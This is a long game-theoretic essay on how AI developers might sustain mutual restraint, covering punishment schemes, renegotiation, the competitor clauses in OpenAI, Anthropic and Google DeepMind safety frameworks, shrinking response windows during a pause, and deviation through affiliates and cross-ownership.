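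The firms can solve this problem with a punishment that benefits the victim. Suppose a firm that holds back against a competing rival earns 1. After a deviation, the deviator holds back for two rounds while its rival competes, and then both return to restraint. The rival earns 18 in each of those rounds, so it has no reason to forgive early. The deviator accepts because refusing would restart the two rounds. This plan works at discount factors above about 0.58, slightly higher than the 0.57 needed when the punishment is permanent competition. Among AI developers, the firm that had jumped ahead would pause while its rival caught up.

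Firms may also benefit if renegotiating is difficult. McCutcheon (1997), in *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?*, argues that the Sherman Act, the American law that forbids firms to discuss prices in meetings, may help them collude for this reason. Suppose each meeting costs each firm an expected 20 in fines, the discount factor is 0.9, and the punishment for deviating is two rounds of ordinary competition. The firms would still meet once to agree on restraint, because it is worth 60 more to each firm than permanent competition. They would not meet again to cancel a punishment, since that would save each firm only 6 + 5.4 = 11.4. If meetings were free, the firms would cancel every punishment, so the threat would not deter deviation. They would never hold the first meeting if it cost each firm more than 60.

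The same reasoning applies to proposals to let AI developers discuss safety without fear of antitrust law. An exemption would help them agree on a pace, but it would also help them call off retaliation.

Experimental evidence suggests that renegotiation may weaken threats of retaliation less than feared. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) let participants send each other messages in a game where they could collude only if they expected cheating to be punished. Credible threats made before play helped collusion most, and promises helped too. The opportunity to renegotiate also increased collusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Cooper and Kühn attribute this to a highly effective form of punishment that renegotiation made possible and that did little harm to the punisher. When participants had to choose from a limited set of messages,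 however, they made no credible threats, although the set allowed them.

### What one developer can do to another

A sanction deters a rival only if the developer refrains from using it while the rival shows restraint. Much of what developers do to one another in ordinary competition therefore cannot serve as a deterrent.

| Sanction | Cost to the developer that uses it | Speed | Would a rival believe the threat? |
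|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | Computing power, and possibly more danger | Days if a finished model is waiting, otherwise months | Yes, if the developer has spare capacity and gains by racing |
| Cutting prices | Rises with the developer's own sales | Days | More likely if the cut is brief or the developer's sales are small |
| Hiring the rival's staff | High salaries | Months | Yes, but the developer would probably hire them anyway |
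| Withholding research | Some loss of reputation and recruits | Months | Only if the developer now shares something the rival needs |
| Public criticism | Very little | Hours | Yes, but the damage may be small |

Price cuts cost the largest sellers the most. A developer with sales of 50 that cuts its prices by a fifth loses 10 in revenue if it sells no more than before, while a rival with sales of 10 loses only 2 by matching the cut. A few months of lower revenue may also matter little to a rival that is trying to gain a lasting lead.

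Hiring can put real pressure on rivals without being retaliation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few candidates have done this, he reports, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This account comes from Anthropic's own chief executive, but the mechanism is plausible. It is not retaliation because it rewards good practice all the time, and Anthropic would want the same recruits even if its rivals behaved perfectly.

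Developers may have little research left to withhold in retaliation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic already removes confidential information from its risk reports if it could help other developers move faster. OpenAI has more to withdraw. It has published how well its successive models predict text, partly to help establish a common measure of progress (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). But if it stopped publishing these results, rivals would find it harder to see whether OpenAI itself was holding back.

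Rivals can believe a threat of public criticism because a firm loses little by carrying it out. How much the criticism hurts depends on whether customers, employees and lawmakers listen, and they may discount complaints from a competitor.

### Answering a race with a race

Speeding up can do the most damage to a rival that breaks restraint, but it may also endanger the firm that retaliates. This conflict does not arise in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where a second racer that stays level with the first adds no danger.

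Suppose instead, as Gan does, that each racing developer adds its own hazard. With the pacing model's earlier numbers (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), a firm gains 1.0 in profit growth by racing when its rival does, because (1 − g)α = 1.0. It will therefore retaliate only if its own racing adds a hazard below 1.0. If the rival's racing creates a hazard of 0.6, continuing to pace is worth 0.278. Racing in return is worth 0.313 if it adds another 0.6, but only 0.263 if it adds 1.2.

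If both firms would add the same hazard by racing, the threat of retaliation is credible whenever they need it. If each would add 1.2, neither would retaliate, but neither would want to deviate, because racing alone would be worth 0.370, less than the 0.400 from joint pacing. The threat fails if the firm that has to retaliate would add much more hazard than the deviator. When the deviator adds 0.6 and the other firm would add 1.2, the deviator earns 0.476 by racing alone and can expect the other firm not to retaliate.

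The same thing can happen if the firms are equally dangerous but disagree about the hazard. A firm that believes each racer adds 1.2 to the hazard will not race in response to a rival that does. A rival that puts the figure at 0.6 can exploit this if it knows how worried the other firm is. A developer with a reputation for caution may therefore struggle to convince rivals that it would race in response.

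Even firms that would each respond to racing by racing may agree to a truce. In the original model with a shared hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if they called off the race and paced instead. If the deviator had built a lead before its rival noticed, a truce that left the lead in place would reward the deviation.

Fudenberg and Koh describe a safer pattern. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader goes no further than a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until its rival or safety catches up. Like the two-round penance in the pricing example, this benefits the firm that the deviator had overtaken. If only the leader's capability creates danger, the other firm can catch up without adding to it.

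### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they look for and the precautions they plan to take. All three frameworks include passages about what other developers do, and these can be read as conditional strategies. A company might use such a passage to threaten a rival that drops its precautions, to reassure a rival that keeps them, or merely to permit itself to match a less careful rival.

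Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, states that OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer builds or releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

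The clause is a weak threat because OpenAI does not promise to respond and rules out any response that would add much danger. A rival that dropped its safeguards could expect to keep part of its advantage. OpenAI justifies the clause on the grounds that such a rival would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause had drawn criticism. One concern is that companies will keep lowering their standards in response to one another. If every developer observed OpenAI's conditions, this could not begin, because a developer may lower its standards only towards those of a rival that is already less careful. But a single developer without such conditions could draw the others down to just above its own level. The terms may also change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported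 in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

**Anthropic reassures.** Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
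- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

In the second commitment, Anthropic promises careful rivals that it will not exploit their restraint, but it makes no threat. If one competitor drops its precautions, the commitment lapses and Anthropic may carry on, though it writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. The promise also depends on evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive developer could keep it from taking effect for all the others. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation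 applies.

These commitments may soon matter. One test for a "highly capable" model is whether Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Zinner reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model met the threshold, and was still working out what the determination implied.

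Anthropic's original 2023 policy did not depend on what rivals did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic abandoned this approach in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". An executive told Semafor that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

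Game theory partly supports this argument. If Anthropic pauses unconditionally, a rival earns 18 in every round by racing and is never punished for it. A conditional promise gives the rival a reason to hold back, but only if it believes that Anthropic would otherwise move faster and will keep its word if the rival holds back too.

The rewrite may have made the second belief harder to sustain. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold a company accountable for breaking a promise. According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new flexibility with tying oneself to the mast. Others can rely on a binding commitment because the company can't reverse it. Anthropic's board can change the policy, and the company doesn't have to publish a new version before the day it takes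 effect, so rivals might get no warning.

**Google DeepMind leaves open how it would respond to its rivals.** Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, says that certain precautions would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". The passage explains why a company might want to match its rivals, but it contains no threat or promise. Rivals could read it as an invitation to adopt the same precautions or as an advance excuse for not taking them.

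Google DeepMind (2025) earlier called security a collective-action problem, in which one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. The argument is strong for theft, since a thief can steal a similar model from whoever guards it least. It is weaker for accidents inside a company, which its own precautions can prevent whatever its rivals do. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the update overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Without outside checks, rivals have little evidence for predicting how Google DeepMind would respond to them.

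None of the three companies uses these clauses to make the kind of credible threat that worked best in Cooper and Kühn's experiment. A developer could go further without threatening an open-ended race by committing to match any restraint that an outside evaluator had verified, catch up with a rival that broke it, and then slow down again. Rivals would have good reason to believe the threat, because a developer that had fallen behind would usually want to catch up anyway.

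## Fast product cycles and shrinking time to respond

A credible threat of retaliation can still fail to deter a firm if the retaliation would come too late. In a fast-moving market, firms that meet and react often can retaliate sooner, which strengthens restraint. But if new products keep driving out old ones, a firm that deviates may leave the market before retaliation has cost it much.

### Quick reactions and short-lived products

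The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to make collusion harder. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that when auctions are larger and rarer, a supplier has more to gain by undercutting its rivals, and the rivals must wait longer to retaliate. Two price-setting firms that meet every period need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain restraint, compared with 0.79 if they meet only every third period. Quick reactions help sustain restraint if firms can see clearly what their rivals did, but acting often on noisy information can make it harder.

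New products, by contrast, make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose that in each period there is a chance m that an outsider launches a product that drives both firms out of the market. Adjusted for the chance of survival, the firms' discount factor falls from δ to δ(1 − m). Ivaldi and colleagues show that the lowest δ at which two price-setting firms can sustain restraint then rises from 0.50 to 1/(2(1 − m)). At a 20% chance per period, it is about 0.63. At 50%, it reaches 1, so no firm that discounts the future at all would hold back. They conclude that competition authorities can worry less about collusion in innovative markets. Where restraint protects the public, however, the same result is a cause for concern.

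With a discount factor of 0.8, the firms in the 10/18/4 example hold back if 0.8(1 − m) ≥ 8/14, so restraint fails once m exceeds about 0.29. If rivals react to a deviation only after two periods, the condition becomes (0.8(1 − m))² ≥ 8/14, and the limit on m falls to about 0.055.

| Periods before rivals react | Largest m at a discount factor of 0.8 | Largest m at a discount factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
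| 1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.055 | 0.16 |
| 3 | Restraint fails even at 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Restraint fails even at 0 | 0.03 |

Restraint therefore depends on how quickly firms react compared with how long their market position lasts. Suppose the interest rate is 10% a year and a product that ruins both firms arrives once every two years on average. The firms can then sustain restraint if they respond to a deviation within about 11 months. If such a product arrives every six months on average, they must respond within about three months. Faster product turnover threatens restraint when firms don't react faster too, but an industry in which both speed up together need not lose its restraint.

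### When one firm expects to win

Ivaldi and colleagues also consider a breakthrough by one of the two firms, which then drives the other out. This cuts retaliation short whichever firm makes the breakthrough. The threshold in their model stays the same even for a firm that expects to win, because its chance of winning is the same whether or not it has deviated. The value of winning therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

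A firm that expects a breakthrough to put it beyond its rival's reach has less to fear than the rival does, if the rival doesn't foresee the breakthrough. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and one firm believes that both will survive every change of product, so it sees no reason for restraint to end. The other privately puts the chance of such a breakthrough at 40% per period. This lowers its effective discount factor to 0.48, so it deviates, and the first firm gets no warning.

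Deviating may also help a firm win, because an early launch can bring in customers, data and revenue for the next product. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 100 to the winner when it arrives, and deviating once permanently raises a firm's chance of winning it. The table shows how large that increase can be before restraint breaks down, at a discount factor of 0.8.

| Chance of a breakthrough per period | Cost of retaliation to the deviator | Largest tolerable increase in the chance of winning |
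|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0 | 66 points |
| 10% | 15.4 | 26 points |
| 20% | 10.7 | 6 points |

At 5%, restraint is safe between evenly matched firms, since neither could raise its chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points. But at 20%, a small advantage is enough to break it. Faster innovation reduces the harm retaliation does to the firm that deviates and makes the prize arrive sooner.

### Why the response window shrinks during a pause

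A firm's response window is the period after it learns of a deviation when a response can still undo the advantage gained. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how this window can become too short during a pause even while everyone complies. The model concerns two countries, not firms, and its numbers are illustrative. It starts the window when secret work begins, so time spent detecting the work uses up part of the window.

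One country leads another by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which at first supply 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as it catches up and must rely mainly on its own slower research. It therefore needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower catches up ln(1 + u)/k months after the leader stops. Here k is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies 80% of the follower's progress, u is about 4 and the follower needs about twice the original lead to catch up.

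Suppose both countries agree to pause capability work for 36 months and continue their safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that starts cheating late in the pause has more computing power to cheat with. The last column compares the monitoring needed to deter the follower with the most that both countries would pay for.

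| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, as a share of the most both would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 57% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 67% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 80% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 97% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 120% |

Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if the other detects the work in time and restarts, both end up with 1.0. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of timely detection is at least

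(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

At the start of the pause, inspectors have 12 months to achieve this. By month 24 they have less than six, so they must monitor about twice as intensively. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a pause over a race. At the assumed cost, that is enough only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9, after which cooperation can no longer be sustained.

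If monitoring cost half as much, the countries could sustain cooperation through month 31.8. The game no longer applies by then, because the scheduled end of the pause is so close that the leader would restart before a secret advance could succeed. The date does not mark a failure of deterrence. At double the cost, the countries would never agree to pause.

Other assumptions change the date just as much. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. The date is the same if restarting is immediate but computing power doubles every three months. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

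An inspection standard that works at first can therefore become too weak. Detecting a secret programme after ten months is soon enough if the programme begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins at month 12. Even with just enough monitoring to deter secret advances, about 68% of them would succeed if anyone attempted them.

Gan also finds that a pause can start too early. If a race carries the 80% chance of catastrophe found in the paper's simulations, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, but the leader would find a restart worthwhile only after 6.1 months. With the original monitoring cost, the countries could therefore sustain the pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

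### What carries over to firms

A company that pauses its research still has to serve its customers, so it may keep buying chips that it could later use to train a model. The gap between two companies' released models would then be a poor measure of how long either has to respond to the other. If a pause also stopped the growth of computing power available for research, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking.

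The dates do not apply to firms because they depend on assumed values of national survival and strategic control, not on profits, and on a six-month lag that is more realistic for countries than for leading firms. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The leading American developers overtake one another much more often than that.

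Closer rivals have less time to respond. In one of Gan's variations, the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research. It catches up in 4.4 months, but the countries need 6.89 months to sustain a pause, so they cannot sustain one unless monitoring becomes cheaper. At half the cost, they would need only 3.45 months and could begin a pause.

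When rivals are level, a firm that cheats takes the lead at once. Whether the other can still respond depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan measures a lead by the progress a full-speed programme would make in its first months. If six months of progress is decisive, cooperation can never be sustained. If 12 months is decisive, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if 18 months is decisive, until month 22.8. For AI developers, a pause would be most fragile if a small technical lead could bring lasting dominance.

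Other features of the model may make it too pessimistic about firms. The countries make only one round of decisions, and a country that breaks the pause can neither stop nor be punished later. Companies that expect to keep competing have more ways to deter one another. The model also assumes passing the paused leader is valuable in itself. In its main simulation, a follower that overtakes a leader waiting out the full pause still reaches the final capability milestone second. A company in the same position might gain some months of sales and then lose the customers it had won.

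### How long AI leads last

Developers have been replacing their models faster. Anthropic released new versions of Opus, then its largest line of models, on 22 May, 5 August and 24 November 2025, 75 and 111 days apart. According to *平均6天一个新旗舰!大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 followed on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026. These releases were 57 and 60 days apart.

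The same article counts 14 flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days. Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 in the second. These counts partly depend on how companies divide up their products. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, but all three belonged to the same generation.

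AI developers also hold the lead for less time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index of model capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the top position has changed 17 times since another model overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. AGI-Signal's *GPT-6、Gemini、Muse密集迭代，大模型王座不再稳固* (2026) describes an extreme case in September 2026, when one new model overtook another within five hours.

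A company can keep its lead for longer than any one of its models, because the model that overtakes its best one is sometimes its own. Globaia, whose dashboard uses Epoch AI's data, counts only 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, the blogger argues that OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024 and led the field for a while. Anthropic then made a similar jump in late 2025 and took the lead.

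Customers also switch quickly. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a six-week half-life for AI models in use, based on data from the web-hosting company Vercel. Vercel's customers build software, so the data may overstate how fast other users switch.

In the calculations above, m should be the chance that a ruinous product ends the rivalry, which is much lower than the chance that a new model takes first place. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost the top position and later released stronger models. Their rivalry continues across product generations, so a company can still face retaliation after its current model becomes obsolete.

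Short leads have mixed effects on restraint. A developer that releases early may gain only a few weeks before someone catches up, so it has less reason to break restraint. But waiting also uses up a larger share of the lead. If a model would otherwise lead for seven weeks, a developer that waits four weeks for safety tests while its rivals do not will lose more than half of that time. It loses much less if its rivals wait too.

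Past turnover is also weak evidence about a time when AI systems do most AI research. 新智元 cites an Anthropic report that Claude could lead less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% by August. If a better model speeds up work on the next one enough, the leading company's advantage may grow, and rivals would have less chance to catch up.

### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

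Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), covering 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed these data for METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. An improvement that took a year at the earlier rate would take about seven weeks at the later one.

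The faster rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once, so the result would be a delayed jump rather than a permanently faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but considers possible because OpenAI's test sample is small.

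Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models such as o1 arrived, when OpenAI's pretraining loss was changing little.

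The reverse seems to have happened in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news item, reports that METR researchers noted on 5 December that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in loss. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining changed, but not that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

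If pretraining continues at the faster rate, three months of secret work would bring as much progress as 21 months did before. A rival could still catch up in about three months if its methods were equally good, but would otherwise need much longer. Some parts of a response, such as building data centres and hiring researchers, may not get any faster.

Pachocki has proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that limiting pretraining alone would give developers a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, and time to find better training methods. Those better methods would have an effect similar to the growth of computing power in Gan's model. The longer developers waited at a limit, the faster one of them could advance after breaking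 the agreement, and the less time the others would have to respond.

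## Competition through affiliates, partners and suppliers

A firm can break mutual restraint through another company. A developer might hold back its own models while financing a smaller lab that races, and a chip maker might avoid competing with its largest customers while funding companies that do. Rivals then have to work out whom to retaliate against. But these ties can support restraint, because firms that deal with each other in many places have more to lose if it breaks down.

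### Firms that meet in several markets

Two companies that compete in both cloud computing and AI models can respond to aggression in one market with aggression in the other. Economists call the resulting caution mutual forbearance. More contact between firms does not necessarily produce more forbearance, because a firm that expects retaliation in both markets has no reason to limit its own aggression to one.

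Suppose the firms meet in two identical markets, each with the 10/18/4 profits. A firm that deviates in both gains 16 at once and loses 12 in every later round. The critical discount factor is 16/28, or 0.57, the same as in a single market. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, called this the irrelevance result and showed that contact can help sustain restraint when the firms or the markets differ, because spare deterrence in one market can then make up for a shortage in another.

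For example, suppose a lone deviator earns 30 instead of 18 in the second market. At a discount factor of 0.75, retaliation costs a deviator 18 per market. Deviating gains a firm 8 in the first market, which is 10 less than it loses, and 20 in the second, which is 2 more than it loses. If the firms treat the markets separately, they can sustain restraint only in the first. If they threaten to respond to any deviation by competing in both markets, a firm that deviates in both gains 28 and loses 36, so restraint holds in both.

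Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example of two price-setting firms that need a discount factor of at least 0.50 to sustain restraint in one market and 0.707 in another, where the future counts for less. If they link the markets, they can sustain restraint in both at 0.618. Linking markets can also help them keep prices up alongside a third firm. Suppose the two firms have one market to themselves and share another with the third. At a discount factor of 0.60, three firms with equal shares could not keep the price up in the shared market. But the pair can give the third firm 40% of that market, just enough to stop it undercutting them, and use the spare deterrence from their private market to keep each other in line.

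The irrelevance result also assumes that firms care only about the sum of their profits. According to *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, managers' pay, taxes and limited access to finance often make an extra unit of profit worth less to a firm that is already doing well. Multimarket contact then always makes collusion easier, even when the markets are identical. If a firm's utility is the square root of its total profit, linking two 10/18/4 markets lowers the critical discount factor from 0.53 to 0.48, because losing collusive profits in both markets at once hurts the firm more than twice as much as losing them in one.

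Slumps that look like cheating can reverse the benefit. In another of Thomas's examples, each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of such a slump, and firms respond to one by competing for ever.

| | Restraint survives in both | In one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms treat the markets separately | 9/16 | 6/16 | 1/16 |
| Trouble in either ends restraint in both | 9/16 | 0 | 7/16 |

On average, firms maintain restraint in 1.5 markets if they treat them separately and in only 1.1 if they link them. Thomas also finds that linking markets does not raise profits when both have very little noise. Firms gain from linking by punishing leniently after a bad result in one market and harshly after bad results in both. But if slumps are rare, a firm can cheat in one market, expect the other to look normal, and blame bad luck.

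The best-known evidence comes from airlines. Evans and Kessides (1994), in *Living by the "Golden Rule"*, found that fares on the 1,000 largest domestic routes in the United States were higher where the carriers also met on many other routes. We can't tell from higher fares alone why the carriers held back, but a Northwest Airlines executive explained it in testimony. Northwest had cut fares on half-empty night flights to the West Coast, and Continental quickly cut prices in important Northwest markets. The executive then told Northwest's pricing analysts to "Live by the Golden Rule", so that they would not provoke another carrier by cutting fares in its home market.

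Firms can also hold back by staying out of each other's markets, as Byford and Gans (2014) show in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, which extends Bernheim and Whinston's model. Suppose each of two firms earns 10 per round alone in its home market, and two firms sharing a market earn 4 each. A firm that enters the other's market earns 14 for one round. The other then enters in return, and each earns 8 per round from then on. Staying out is therefore at least as profitable as entering if the discount factor is at least 4/6, about 0.67.

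This arrangement works only if the firms' home markets are similar in value. If one firm's home market is worth twice as much as the other's, the firm with the smaller market earns 10 by staying out and 4 + 8 = 12 after both have entered. The threat of retaliation cannot keep it out, because it earns more from open competition than from restraint.

### Deviating through an affiliate

Suppose a firm keeps its own products within the agreed restraint and earns 10 a round, while an affiliate breaks the restraint and earns an extra 8 a round. The firm owns a share s of the affiliate, so its part of the gain is 8s. In each round, rivals trace the deviation to the owner with probability q. If they do, everyone competes from the next round on, which cuts the owner's profit to 4 a round and ends the affiliate's extra profit.

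Being identified costs the owner 6 in every later round, worth 6δ/(1 − δ) today. The owner faces the same choice each round until rivals identify it, so restraint holds if

8s ≤ q × 6δ/(1 − δ).

At a discount factor of 0.8, the right-hand side is 24q, so the condition becomes q ≥ s/3. If a firm owns half of an affiliate, restraint holds only if the firm's rivals have at least a 17% chance per round of tracing the affiliate's deviation back to the firm. If the chance is 10%, the owner expects a payoff of about 55.7 from letting the affiliate deviate and 50 from restraint.

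| Owner's share of the affiliate | Lowest q at δ = 0.6 | At δ = 0.8 | At δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 22% | 8% | 4% |
| 50% | 44% | 17% | 7% |
| 100% | 89% | 33% | 15% |

A small stake alone gives its owner little reason to deviate, but the owner may gain more in other ways, such as by selling to the company. Suppose a chip maker owns 5% of a company and earns an extra 3 a round by selling it the chips it needs to deviate. With the 0.4 from its stake, the chip maker gains 3.4 in total. At a discount factor of 0.8, rivals need a 14% chance of tracing the deviation to the chip maker to deter it. If it gained only through its stake, they would need a chance of less than 2%.

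An affiliate can also take customers from its owner. If a half-owned affiliate takes customers worth 2 a round from its owner, the owner's net gain falls from 4 to 2, and a q of 8% is enough to deter the owner. Indirect competition is therefore most tempting when the affiliate takes business only from rivals.

Retaliation must also reach the affiliate. If rivals punish the owner but the affiliate keeps earning its extra 8, the probability of identification (q) needed to deter the owner of a half-owned affiliate rises from 17% to 50%. If the owner's stake is above 60%, even certain identification would not deter it, because its share of the affiliate's continuing gain exceeds what it loses from retaliation.

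### Who answers for an affiliate

An affiliate's owner is often easy to identify, because company filings and press releases list many of a start-up's investors. Rivals dispute whether the investor ordered the affiliate's behaviour, could have prevented it, or only profits from it.

Firms might hold every investor responsible for whatever its affiliates do. They would then have a high chance, q, of identifying a guilty owner, but they would also punish investors for decisions those investors had no power over. If an owner that keeps to the understanding still has a 5% chance per round of being blamed for its affiliate, restraint is worth less to it, since it may suffer retaliation anyway. For a half-owned affiliate at a discount factor of 0.8, rivals would then need a 25% chance of identifying a guilty owner to sustain restraint, up from 17%.

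Rivals avoid most false accusations if they hold an owner responsible for its affiliate's conduct only when they can prove it gave an instruction. But an owner rarely needs to give one, because it can appoint managers who want to race, or simply provide the money and wait. Rivals could instead judge investors by what they control, such as board votes, the next instalment of funding or the supply of chips. An investor that controls none of these can do little to stop its affiliate, so punishing it would only discourage investment. An investor that can withhold the next instalment has some influence even without a board vote.

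Firms also need to settle which affiliates their restraint covers before a dispute arises. Two developers might agree about release dates but never discuss whether the agreement covers a lab that one of them partly owns. When the lab first launched a product aggressively, the other developer would see a betrayal, while the part-owner would see the lab's own business decision.

### When rivals own part of each other

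Ownership works differently when the affiliate is a rival, because a firm that owns part of a competitor reduces the value of its own investment when it takes that competitor's customers. Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel (2006), in *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion*, studied passive stakes, which bring a share of profits but no say in decisions. In their model of price competition, a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder.

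When two price-setting firms each own a fraction α of the other, collusion gives each firm half of the market's profit plus a share of its rival's income. A firm that undercuts its rival captures the whole market, but its stake in the rival then returns only part of its own profit. Cross-ownership therefore lowers the critical discount factor from 0.50 to (1 − α)/2, which is 0.375 when each firm owns a quarter of the other.

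A stake held by only one of the two firms does much less to sustain collusion. It lowers that firm's threshold to 0.375, but the other firm's stays at 0.50. Collusion depends on the firm most tempted to deviate, and that firm's incentives have not changed. Gilo and colleagues find more generally that a firm's larger stake in a rival is sure to help only if every firm holds a stake in some rival, the firm most tempted to deviate has a direct or indirect stake in the investing firm, and the firm it invests in is not among the most tempted.

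Cross-ownership can make it safer for a firm to deviate from collusion, because it softens the competition that serves as punishment. This happens in Malueg's 1992 model, which Gilo and colleagues describe, where firms choose how much to produce and so still earn something after collusion breaks down. The effect is absent from models in which price competition eliminates all profit.

Both effects appear in the 10/18/4 example. Suppose the people who run each firm count 20% of the rival's profit as their own, and the victim of a deviation earns 1. If each firm still earns 4 under mutual competition, the critical discount factor falls from 0.57 to 0.46. But if the firms compete more gently and each earn 7, the factor rises from 0.57 to 0.63. In this example, the links start to weaken restraint once profits under competition exceed about 6.

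Gilo and colleagues believe that the restraining effect usually dominates, since firms would otherwise have no reason to invest in rivals. This argument is weak in the case of AI, where a stake in a rival can pay for itself. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes an investor that marked up its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in one quarter of 2026.

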